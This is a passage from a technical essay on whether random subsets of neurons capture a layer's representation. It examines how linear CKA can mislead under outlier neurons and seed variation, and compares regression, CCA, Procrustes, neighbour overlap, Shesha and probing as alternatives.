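Nanda and colleagues expected scores to vary a lot between random picks of neurons if redundancy were confined to particular parts of a layer, so they took the small variation they found as a sign that the redundancy is diffuse.

But a layer of uncorrelated neurons with equal variances also passes this test. Its score is the same in every draw, even though it has no redundancy distributed across its neurons.

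A layer with redundancy in only one place can pass too. Suppose a layer has 2,048 neurons with equal variance. The first 1,024 are eight copies each of 128 different signals, and the other 1,024 are uncorrelated with every other neuron. A random tenth of the layer contains about 102 neurons from each half, give or take seven, so every draw has nearly the same mixture. The average score is about 0.58, with a standard deviation of only 0.02.

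Large random subsets resemble one another because they average over many neurons. In the covariance form of linear CKA, the numerator is a sum with one term for each chosen neuron, equal to the total of the squared entries in that neuron's row of the covariance matrix. If these terms typically differ from their mean by 50%, the sum varies by about 22% between random sets of five neurons, but by only 3% between random sets of 205 out of 2,048. The denominator tends to rise and fall with the numerator, so the score usually varies even less. The averaging works even if the neurons are uncorrelated.

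A large spread would show that a few neurons have an unusual influence on the score, but a small spread over five draws is weaker evidence that there are no such neurons.

### A neuron that most draws miss

In a layer of 1,000 uncorrelated neurons, where 999 have variance 1 and one has variance 100, the squared variances add up to 999 + 10,000 = 10,999. A random tenth of the neurons scores √(10,099/10,999) = 0.96 if it includes the high-variance neuron and √(100/10,999) = 0.10 if it doesn't.

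Each draw has a 90% chance of missing the dominant neuron, so all five draws miss it 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The experimenter then reports a mean score of 0.10 with no spread, although the average over all possible subsets is 0.18. If exactly one draw includes the neuron, the mean is 0.27 and the error bars are wide. Two people could run the same experiment on the same network and describe its layer in opposite ways.

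We would need 29 draws for a 95% chance of including the neuron at least once. Checking the neurons' variances is much easier. If one neuron stands out, we can report separate averages for subsets with and without it.

High scores with a small spread rule out a single dominant neuron. If one neuron dominated the adversarially trained ResNet50, most random tenths of the layer would exclude it and score low, but the published average was above 0.9. A small group of neurons could still produce these scores. Suppose 50 of the 2,048 neurons moved together and had far more variance than the rest. About 99.5% of random tenths would include at least one of them and score close to 1. Five draws would almost certainly give a high mean and tiny error bars, even if the other 98% of the layer had no redundancy.

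### Outlier neurons in transformers

Dominant neurons are common in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that one to five "rogue" dimensions drove most of the variability in standard measures of similarity between words in context. Removing a single dimension often completely changed which words looked similar. The model's behaviour depended on these dimensions much less than the similarity measures did, and they seemed to handle a small part of the model's abilities, such as punctuation and position.

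Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found a few activations that can be 100,000 times larger than others. In LLaMA2-7B they occur in two fixed dimensions, and only at the first token of a text and the first full stop or line break. Their values hardly depend on the text, but they are necessary because they act as constant offsets in the model's computations. An activation can therefore be indispensable to a network while carrying almost no information about the input.

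Large activations affect linear CKA only if they vary between rows of the activation matrix, because centring removes anything constant. Suppose two neurons in a layer of 4,096 jump by 1,000 at the first token of every 512-token text. Apart from these jumps, all the neurons have variance 1 and are uncorrelated with each other. If the matrix has a row for every token, the jump gives each of the two neurons a variance of about 1,950. A random tenth of the layer then scores about 1 if it includes either neuron and about 0.005 if it includes neither, which happens in 81% of draws. If we leave out the first tokens, or use only the first tokens, the jump has no effect and every random tenth scores 0.32. The choice of tokens can therefore change the score more than any of the three kinds of seed.

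In real models, large activations often come with concentrated variance. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) measured activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. In models with such large activations in their middle layers, one or two principal components were enough to explain 50% to 90% of the variance there. Llama-3-8B's largest activations grew gradually to only 30 or 40 in the final layers, and models of this kind needed hundreds of components.

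In *LastOPD*, Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied how to train a small language model to imitate a larger one. Before this training, the middle layers of Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B had an average linear CKA of 0.98, although the two models scored 24% and 83% on a mathematics test. Almost all pairings of middle layers had similarly high CKA. The researchers then removed the 1% of neurons with the largest average activations (20 of 2,048 in the small model and 25 of 2,560 in the large one). This changed which layers matched best, generally in favour of layers at similar relative depths.

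Yang and colleagues compared whole layers of different models, not subsets with their own layer. But if 1% of the neurons can influence CKA so much, a subset's score for the same layers probably depends heavily on how many of those neurons it includes. The researchers found such outliers in all five models they surveyed, with the largest neuron's average activation between 32 and 83 times the median. The outliers were also useful, since the small model usually ended up worse at mathematics when the researchers left them out of the imitation target.

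The training recipe affects whether outliers appear. In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026), one dimension was the largest outlier in 54% of the layers of a 160-million-parameter model and in 92% of the layers of a 290-million-parameter model. Adding a normalisation step to the attention mechanism suppressed the outliers. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites a 1.4-billion-parameter model that avoided the usual outliers because its developers chose a different optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights. Subset scores may therefore differ between two recipes because of a few outlier neurons rather than the redundancy of the others. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* that a single input channel controls whether massive activations emerge, and that its position is fixed within a given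 model.

*All Bark and No Bite* recommends standardising the dimensions before measuring similarity. In the layer with one neuron of variance 100, this gives every random tenth of the neurons a score of 0.32. Standardising can also amplify noise, so it is best to report the score with and without this step.

These findings don't show that the ResNet50 scores are wrong, because ResNet50 is a convolutional network and its penultimate layer may have no comparable outliers. The risk of wrong scores is greater for transformers, including vision transformers, where Sun and colleagues also studied massive activations.

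### What networks trained from different seeds share

Kornblith and colleagues introduced linear CKA partly to find out whether networks learn similar representations from different initial weights. In their layer-matching test on CIFAR-10, linear CKA was right 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, and the measures based on canonical correlation between 1.4% and 15.1%. CKA's advantage was smaller in transformers, where the other measures also did reasonably well.

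They also found that similarity between seeds rose towards 1 as layers got wider, and that it levelled off at smaller widths in early layers than in later ones. To see what the networks had in common, they took the principal components of one network and checked how the other network's Gram matrix acted on them. The two networks mainly shared the components with the largest variance. In the last layer before the classifier, which had 64 neurons, they shared about ten dimensions, matching the number of classes in CIFAR-10.

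The bias of plain CKA in wide layers could account for part of the rise in CKA with width, especially if a convolutional layer has a separate column for every position in the image. The trend can also reverse in very large networks. Nguyen and colleagues traced long runs of similar layers to a few dominant images, and the layers in these runs were highly dissimilar between seeds because the dominant images could differ. The dominant images had blue backgrounds in one network and white backgrounds in another trained from a different seed.

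Similarity between seeds can be high when redundancy within each network is low, and vice versa. Suppose blue images and white images each make up 5% of the dataset, and one network has a component that separates the blue images from all the others, while a network trained from another seed has one that separates the white images. If these components account for nearly all the variance, the CKA between the two networks is only about 0.003. But if each component is spread evenly over the neurons, a random tenth of the neurons in either layer has a CKA close to 1 with the full layer.

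The reverse can happen because rotating a layer doesn't change its CKA with another layer. Suppose two networks arrange the inputs identically along ten equally strong dimensions, so their CKA is 1. In the first network, the ten dimensions are spread evenly over 2,048 neurons, and a random tenth of the neurons scores 0.98. In the second, ten neurons carry one dimension each, and the rest are almost inactive. A random tenth of these neurons scores about 0.25 on average, and about 35% of draws miss all ten neurons that carry a dimension.

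Two networks trained with the same recipe are unlikely to differ this much, because most training methods and activation functions act on neurons individually, which limits how freely a representation can rotate from one seed to the next. Subset scores may well be similar across seeds, but researchers have to measure them to find out. The shared dimensions that Kornblith and colleagues found can't answer this, since they describe what the layer represents and not how it divides that representation among its neurons. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025), which uses CKA to compare language models from different seeds, also cautions that the score doesn't identify which features the models share.

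Nanda and colleagues trained nine ResNet50s with dropout or DeCov, and the networks' probe curves barely differed. This evidence is indirect, but it suggests that the seed probably has little effect on probe curves for that architecture. It is weaker evidence about the seed's effect on CKA, because networks with similar probe curves can have very different subset scores.

### Drawing subsets inside several networks

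To learn about a training recipe, we need to compute the subset score within each of several networks and then compare the scores. *Logic Before Language* (2026) does this with a different score. It computes the CKA between every pair of layers within a language model, then checks how much these values change across three training seeds. The average change was small for every type of model tested. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) trained five seeds on each of five collections of text. It uses CKA between seeds to measure reproducibility and reports the participation ratio separately.

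For subset scores, the design could work as follows:

1. Obtain several networks that differ only in their training seed, and choose the layer in advance.
2. Run the same inputs through all of them.
3. In each network, draw many random subsets of each size and compute their debiased scores.
4. Average the scores within each network, and treat each average as one observation.

The draws of neurons are nested within networks, because neuron 17 in one network has no particular connection to neuron 17 in another. Networks that come from the same pretrained model are an exception. Yang and colleagues found that two such models shared 93% of their most active neurons. For networks related in this way, using the same subsets in both makes the comparison more precise.

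Let m be the number of networks and r the number of draws in each. If the true network averages have standard deviation s_net, and draws within a network have standard deviation s_draw, the standard error of the overall average is:

√(s_net²/m + s_draw²/(m × r))

More draws shrink only the second term. Suppose s_net is 0.05 and s_draw is 0.01:

| Networks | Draws per network | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
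| 1 | 5 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.050 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.022 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.016 |

An experimenter who took five draws from one network and ignored the training seed would calculate a standard error of 0.0045, which is 11 times too small for a claim about the recipe. For such a claim, one draw from each of five networks is far more useful than a thousand draws from one network.

The values of s_net and s_draw here are invented, and the real ones will depend on the architecture and the layer. The training seed can be the largest source of variation in some representational measures. *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning* (2026), a study of neural representations across subjects, attributes 57% to 69% of the variance in its measures to the seed. Those measures are not subset scores, so the seed's share of the variance in subset scores may be different.

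The formula also leaves out the error from sampling the inputs. All the networks process the same inputs, so adding networks doesn't average this error away. Sellam and colleagues deal with a similar problem using the Multi-Bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples both the training seeds and the test examples, with replacement, and recalculates the result each time. They proved that it works for measures that average a score over examples, such as accuracy. CKA compares pairs of inputs, so their proof doesn't cover it.

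Resampling inputs with replacement also gives debiased CKA roughly the same bias as plain CKA. The correction leaves out each row's comparison with itself, but a resampled dataset contains duplicate rows. With n inputs, an average of n − 1 off-diagonal entries compare an input with its own duplicate, almost as many as the n diagonal entries that the correction removes. It is safer to divide the inputs into separate groups and compare their scores, or to leave out one group at a time. Resampling whole networks is fine because each network has its own subset score.

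Comparing every pair among ten networks gives 45 scores, but these are not independent observations because each network appears in nine pairs. Kornblith and colleagues calculated their standard errors with the jackknife, which recalculates a result repeatedly, leaving out a different part of the data each time. Leaving out one network at a time, along with all its pairs, accounts for the overlap.

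A report should give the number of networks, draws and inputs, and show a separate curve for each network. It should list the standard deviation between draws and the standard deviation between networks separately, because a single error bar that combines them hides which is large. It should also state how much of the sum of squared variances comes from the neuron with the largest variance, so readers can judge whether there were enough draws.

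Choosing the layer in advance avoids another source of inflated scores. Gröger and colleagues point out that the more scores there are to choose from, the higher the highest one tends to be by chance. An experimenter who tests every layer and reports only the most redundant one will therefore tend to find more redundancy in deeper networks. If the experimenter must search across layers, the no-redundancy control should include the same search.

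Comparing training recipes requires several networks trained with each recipe. The two ResNet50s that Nanda and colleagues compared came from different collections of published weights, so they differed in more than adversarial training. The gap between their CKA curves is large compared with the spread over draws, so it is a reliable difference between those two networks. Attributing it to adversarial training would require repeating the comparison with several networks of each type and otherwise identical training.

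Training so many networks takes a lot of computation, but public collections greatly reduce the amount needed for some of this work. Sellam and colleagues released their 25 copies of BERT, each of which took about four and a half days to train on 16 specialised chips. *PolyPythias* (2025) provides language models in five sizes, each trained with ten seeds, and found training largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. Ding and colleagues trained 100 copies of a small ResNet on the image dataset CIFAR-10, which shows that many repetitions are feasible for small networks.

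## Measures to run beside CKA

Most other measures take little extra work once an experimenter has the activations and the random subsets. Each tests something that a subset's CKA score does not, and each can mislead in a different way.

### Predicting the discarded neurons

Linear regression is the most direct test of whether the kept neurons can stand in for the discarded ones. The experimenter splits the inputs into two groups and uses the first to find the weights B that best predict the discarded neurons from the kept ones. The second group then gives:

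R² = 1 − ‖X_D − X_S B‖² / ‖X_D‖²

X_D contains the discarded neurons' activations and X_S the kept neurons' activations, both after subtracting the first group's means. R² is 1 if the predictions are perfect and 0 if they are no better than always predicting each neuron's average.

The result can be meaningless unless the fit is tested on a second group of inputs. After centring, a neuron's activations on n inputs are a list of n numbers that sum to zero, and such lists have only n − 1 dimensions. Weighted sums of n − 1 linearly independent neurons can therefore reproduce any such list exactly, even a random one. A smaller subset of k neurons fits, by chance, an average of k/(n − 1) of the variance of an unrelated neuron, which is 41% for 205 neurons and 500 inputs. In this example, the same weights do worse on new inputs than guessing the average, with an R² of about −0.7.

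A ridge penalty, which discourages large weights, limits this overfitting. The experimenter should choose its size using only the first group of inputs. A heavy penalty makes low-variance directions harder to use, which brings back some of CKA's bias toward high-variance ones.

The error for each neuron matters as well as the total. In the earlier layer of 205 signals with ten copies each, a random tenth of the neurons predicts the discarded neurons with an average R² of 0.61, because about 61% of them have a copy in the subset and an R² of 1, while the rest have an R² of 0. The total can also hide a single neuron that the subset can't predict, like b in the ten-neuron layer.

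The correlation between regression errors is another useful check. Doimo and colleagues used regression to reconstruct a whole layer from a random chunk of its neurons, then measured the average absolute correlation between the errors for different neurons. Small chunks left large, correlated errors because they missed features that several other neurons shared. The correlation fell almost to zero at about the chunk size where R² approached 1, which was roughly 50 neurons on a handwritten-digit task.

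Their regression also predicts the chunk's own neurons, which is trivial. In a layer of uncorrelated neurons with equal variances, a chunk of 100 out of 512 would have an R² of 0.20 for that reason alone. The reported values are far above this, but scoring only the discarded neurons is better.

The leftover errors also behave like noise as the chunk grows. Beyond the critical size, the gap between a chunk's test error and that of an ensemble of networks shrank in proportion to one over the square root of the chunk's size, as it would if each neuron added an independent measurement. However, a trained network normally gives the same activations for the same image, so this "noise" is a fixed function of the image. Uncorrelated errors show that the discarded neurons don't share a signal the chunk missed, but one neuron could still carry a useful signal of its own.

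The ImageNet results are the most relevant to the ResNet50 experiments. Doimo and colleagues trained ResNet50s with up to 8,192 neurons in the last hidden layer, four times the standard width. Even the widest network misclassified about 8% of its training images and showed none of the signs of clones. A chunk of 4,096 neurons could not reconstruct all the relevant variation in the layer. By the earlier estimate, a random fifth of a standard ResNet50's 2,048 neurons has a CKA of about 0.89 with the full layer. The two studies used different images, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but they make regression an obvious next test for the subsets that Nanda and colleagues scored.

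### Correlations that ignore variance

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sum of one set of neurons that correlates best with a weighted sum of the other. It then repeats the search among sums uncorrelated with those already found. The usual summary averages the squared correlations:

CCA = (ρ₁² + ρ₂² + … + ρ_k²)/k

Because it ignores variance, CCA can reveal small shared directions that barely affect linear CKA.

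This average is always 1 for a subset and its own layer if no neuron is an exact linear combination of others. Dividing by p instead of k gives k/p, which is just the fraction of the layer's neurons in the subset.

Comparing the kept neurons with the discarded ones is more informative, but it requires far more inputs than neurons. For unrelated sets, the average squared correlation is about the size of the larger set divided by n − 1, where n is the number of inputs. With 205 kept and 1,843 discarded neurons, this average is about 0.18 on 10,000 inputs and 0.92 on 2,000.

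CCA is also sensitive to noise. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) notes that most of a representation's variability tends to lie in a few dimensions, and that the many noisy dimensions that remain can produce spuriously high correlations. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) therefore keeps only the largest principal components of each set before comparing them. Kang and colleagues, for example, keep ten from each. This makes the measure more stable but discards the low-variance directions that were the reason for using CCA.

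Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps all the directions and gives more weight to those that account for more of the activations. Kornblith and colleagues show that it is closely related to linear regression. In the BERT experiment by Ding and colleagues, it was one of the two measures that detected deleted components earlier than CKA did. Probe accuracy had fallen from 80% to 75% by the time PWCCA detected the deletion, and to 63% by the time CKA did.

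PWCCA failed a different test, though. It gave a lower similarity score to the seventh layers of two BERTs trained from different seeds than to the seventh layer and any other layer within the same network. A measure this sensitive to the seed may also be sensitive to small differences that don't matter.

### Procrustes distance

The other measure in that experiment was Procrustes distance, which detected the deletion when probe accuracy had fallen to 70%. It treats the two representations as sets of points, scales both to the same total variance, and rotates or reflects one set to bring it as close as possible to the other. The squared distance that remains is 2(1 − s), where:

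s = ‖X_S′X‖_* / (‖X_S‖ ‖X‖)

The star marks the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches space along different directions. *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (Harvey, Larsen and Williams, 2023) shows that this formula works for sets of different sizes and gives the same result as padding the smaller set with columns of zeros. It also proves that s depends only on the two Gram matrices, as linear CKA does.

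The numerator of linear CKA sums the squares of the same singular values, so CKA favors high-variance components more than Procrustes does. If a layer has two components with variances of 10 and 1, a subset that captures only the first scores 0.995 by CKA and 0.953 by Procrustes. The difference grows when a layer has many small components. The table compares the measures on a random tenth of the neurons in each of three invented layers of about 2,048 neurons, assuming unlimited inputs.

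| Layer | CKA with the whole layer | Procrustes similarity (s) with the whole layer | Average R² for discarded neurons | CCA with the discarded neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated neurons | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0 | 0 |
| One shared signal, 30% of each neuron's variance | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.005 |
| 205 signals, ten copies of each | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 1 |

CKA is the only measure here that ranks the layer with one shared signal above the layer made of copies. CCA gives the copies a perfect score because every signal in the subset also exists outside it. That score doesn't reflect the absence of about 35% of the layer's signals from the subset, so CCA needs to be used with regression.

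Procrustes still gives more weight to large components. In the ten-neuron layer, {a} scores 0.95 and the complete pair {a, b} scores 0.89. Procrustes is also more sensitive than CKA to a shortage of inputs. On 10,000 inputs, two unrelated sets of 205 neurons have a Procrustes similarity of about 0.12, compared with 0.02 for plain CKA. The Song correction doesn't apply to Procrustes. As with CKA, shuffling each neuron's column separately gives the score to expect without redundancy.

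Harvey and colleagues (2024) proved that the average difference between linear readouts bounds the Procrustes distance from above and below. The Procrustes distance is therefore also related to decoding, but as with CKA, the relation concerns an average over tasks.

### Keeping the same neighbours

For some uses, such as search, it matters mainly whether the same inputs stay close together. Neighbour overlap tests this by listing each input's nearest neighbours according to the subset and according to the whole layer. The Jaccard version divides the number of inputs on both lists by the number on at least one, then averages over all inputs:

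overlap = average of |N_S(i) ∩ N(i)| / |N_S(i) ∪ N(i)|

N_S(i) and N(i) are the two lists of neighbours for input i. If each list has ten neighbours and the two share five, the input scores 5/15, or one third.

Soares and colleagues identify several weaknesses. The result depends on the chosen number of neighbours, the order within each list has no effect, and ties can leave the lists undefined. Overlap can also be low for harmless reasons. If a classifier maps all its cat photographs to almost the same point, tiny differences determine which ones are nearest, and dropping neurons may change those neighbours without moving any cat photograph closer to the dog photographs.

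Their index based on statements such as "A is closer to B than to C" does not require choosing a number of neighbours, and it did well in the outlier test. If no distances are tied, it reaches 1 only when each point's list of nearest neighbours matches in both representations at every length. Unrelated representations score one half, but a subset of a layer with uncorrelated neurons scores higher against the whole layer, because the subset's neurons contribute to the distances in both. For a random tenth of the neurons, the expected score is about 0.60.

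An average over inputs can hide a few inputs that the subset represents badly. Kolling, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Pointwise Representational Similarity*, score each input separately by taking the cosine between its row in one representation's Gram matrix and its row in the other's. They compared two ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds. Most of the 10,000 test images scored high, but about 710 scored below 0.85, and the networks disagreed most often on images with low scores. Images with high scores also had more neighbours in common across the two networks.

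They then compared a full layer with the same layer minus one neuron. In many cases, the images whose scores changed most came from only one or two classes. Applied to a subset, the same calculation would list the images most affected by the missing neurons, although, like CKA, it gives more weight to large components.

### Two halves of the same layer

Comparing disjoint groups of neurons avoids comparing any neuron with itself. *Geometric Stability* does this with a measure called Shesha:

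1. Divide the layer's neurons at random into two halves.
2. In each half, compute the cosine distance (one minus the cosine) between the activation vectors of every pair of inputs.
3. Compute the Spearman correlation between the two lists of distances, which depends only on their order.
4. Repeat with new random halves, 30 times in the paper, and average the results.

A score near 1 means the halves order the pairs of inputs the same way, and a score near 0 means they hardly agree. Unlike CKA between whole layers, Shesha depends on how the representation is divided among neurons. In one artificial example, rotating a layer onto its principal components lowered Shesha from 0.903 to −0.008, while the CKA between the original and rotated layers stayed at 1.

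CKA and Shesha also differed widely in the paper's test with the strongest components removed. Removing the first component lowered CKA with the original to 0.27, but lowered Shesha only from 0.98 to 0.96. With the top ten removed, CKA was 0.02 and Shesha was still 0.72. The results differ because CKA compares the altered data with the original, while Shesha compares two halves of the altered data. The components were spread randomly over the neurons, so both halves lost the same components and continued to agree.

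Shesha therefore can't show whether a representation is complete, and a high score doesn't show that neurons are copies. In the layer with one shared signal, both halves would order the inputs mainly by that signal, so the score would be close to 1 even though 70% of each neuron's variance is unique to that neuron. Across 170 pretrained vision models, Shesha tended to be lower when the participation ratio was higher, with an average rank correlation of −0.36 over six datasets. We would expect a similar pattern for CKA, based on the formula for the subset curve.

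The paper also tested whether Shesha predicts how much probe accuracy varies between random halves of a layer. After the paper controlled for how well features suited the task, higher Shesha went with more consistent probes on five of the six datasets, all but Flowers. On Flowers, the DINOv2 family had the lowest Shesha of 36 model families, at 0.32, but the most consistent probes. Their accuracy varied between halves with a standard deviation of only 0.05 percentage points, possibly because the features suited the task so well that there was little accuracy left to lose.

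Every split uses half the layer's neurons, so a good result is weak evidence about a random tenth of them. The calculation is easy to repeat with smaller disjoint groups.

### Testing what neurons are used for

Unlike the measures so far, linear probes involve a task. They are most informative when the tasks differ in how fine their distinctions are and the experimenter reports accuracy for each class. Kolling and colleagues trained probes on 50 neurons from the penultimate layer of a ResNet-18, about a tenth of the layer. With random neurons, the probe correctly classified 82% of cats. With the 50 neurons most closely tied to cats, it classified 98% correctly, and with the 50 least closely tied, it classified none correctly. The gain from 82% to 98% may be partly due to the probe labeling more of the other animals as cats. But the result for the least closely tied neurons shows that not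 every tenth of this layer is enough to identify cats, even if random tenths usually do well.

Testing what the existing network depends on requires removing neurons while it runs, and the result depends on the values that replace them. Setting them to zero is simple, but it can give the next layer unusual inputs if the removed neurons normally have positive activations. Replacing each neuron with its average avoids this shift. Replacing it with the regression's prediction tests whether the kept neurons contain the information the rest of the network uses. In the earlier example of two identical neurons with outgoing weights of 51 and −49, setting the second to zero changes the output drastically, while the regression predicts its value exactly, so using that prediction leaves the output unchanged.

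Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, ran a related test across networks, called stitching. They used a linear map to pass one network's activations into the same layer of a network trained from a different seed. When they fitted the map by least squares, accuracy collapsed at several layers. After they trained that map further on the task, the combined network often came close to the original accuracy. R² fell, as it had to, because least squares had already maximized it, but the result shows that the most accurate reconstruction of the activations need not be the one that gives the network its best accuracy.

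They found the same when they restricted the map to 4, 8 or 16 dimensions. Maps trained on the task outperformed those that kept as much variance as possible. In another test, they inserted a linear map into a single network and trained the map to lower its CKA with the original activations while preserving accuracy. CKA fell below 0.7, but accuracy hardly changed.

For a subset, an experimenter could train a map from the kept neurons to the full layer in the same way. Success would show that the kept neurons contain enough information for the rest of the network to do its task. It wouldn't show that the unmodified network could do the task without the other neurons, since the map may compensate for their loss. Removing those neurons without training a map tests this more directly, so it helps to report both results.

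### How the measures rank

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025) compares 24 similarity measures on 14 network architectures and seven datasets. Two of its six tests check whether similarity tracks differences in accuracy or in individual predictions. Three check whether a measure can separate groups of networks trained with different amounts of label noise, misleading shortcuts or altered training data. The last checks whether similarity falls as layers get farther apart.

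No measure was best overall. Linear CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for vision models and 11th for networks that process graphs. Jaccard overlap did best in vision, and neighbour-based measures also did well on graphs. Procrustes was consistently in the top half. Two versions of Procrustes ranked differently, although they differ only in whether they first scale the representations to the same size.

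A measure that ranks well overall can still do badly on individual tests. For ResNet18 on a 100-class version of ImageNet, CKA separated the groups perfectly in the label-noise and shortcut tests, but its correlation with differences in accuracy was only 0.36. Jaccard, the best measure overall for vision models, had a correlation of −0.11 on the same accuracy test. PWCCA ordered the layers of BERT perfectly by distance but had a correlation of only 0.11 with layer distance in ResNet18.

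All six tests compare separately trained networks or different layers, and none compares a subset of neurons with its own layer. A measure that distinguishes two kinds of training can still fail to detect a feature that a subset has lost. Klabunde and colleagues recommend choosing a measure for the task, and choosing one for redundancy would require a separate benchmark. Artificial layers with a known number of copied, shared and unique signals would be a good start, because the experimenter would know what each subset had lost.
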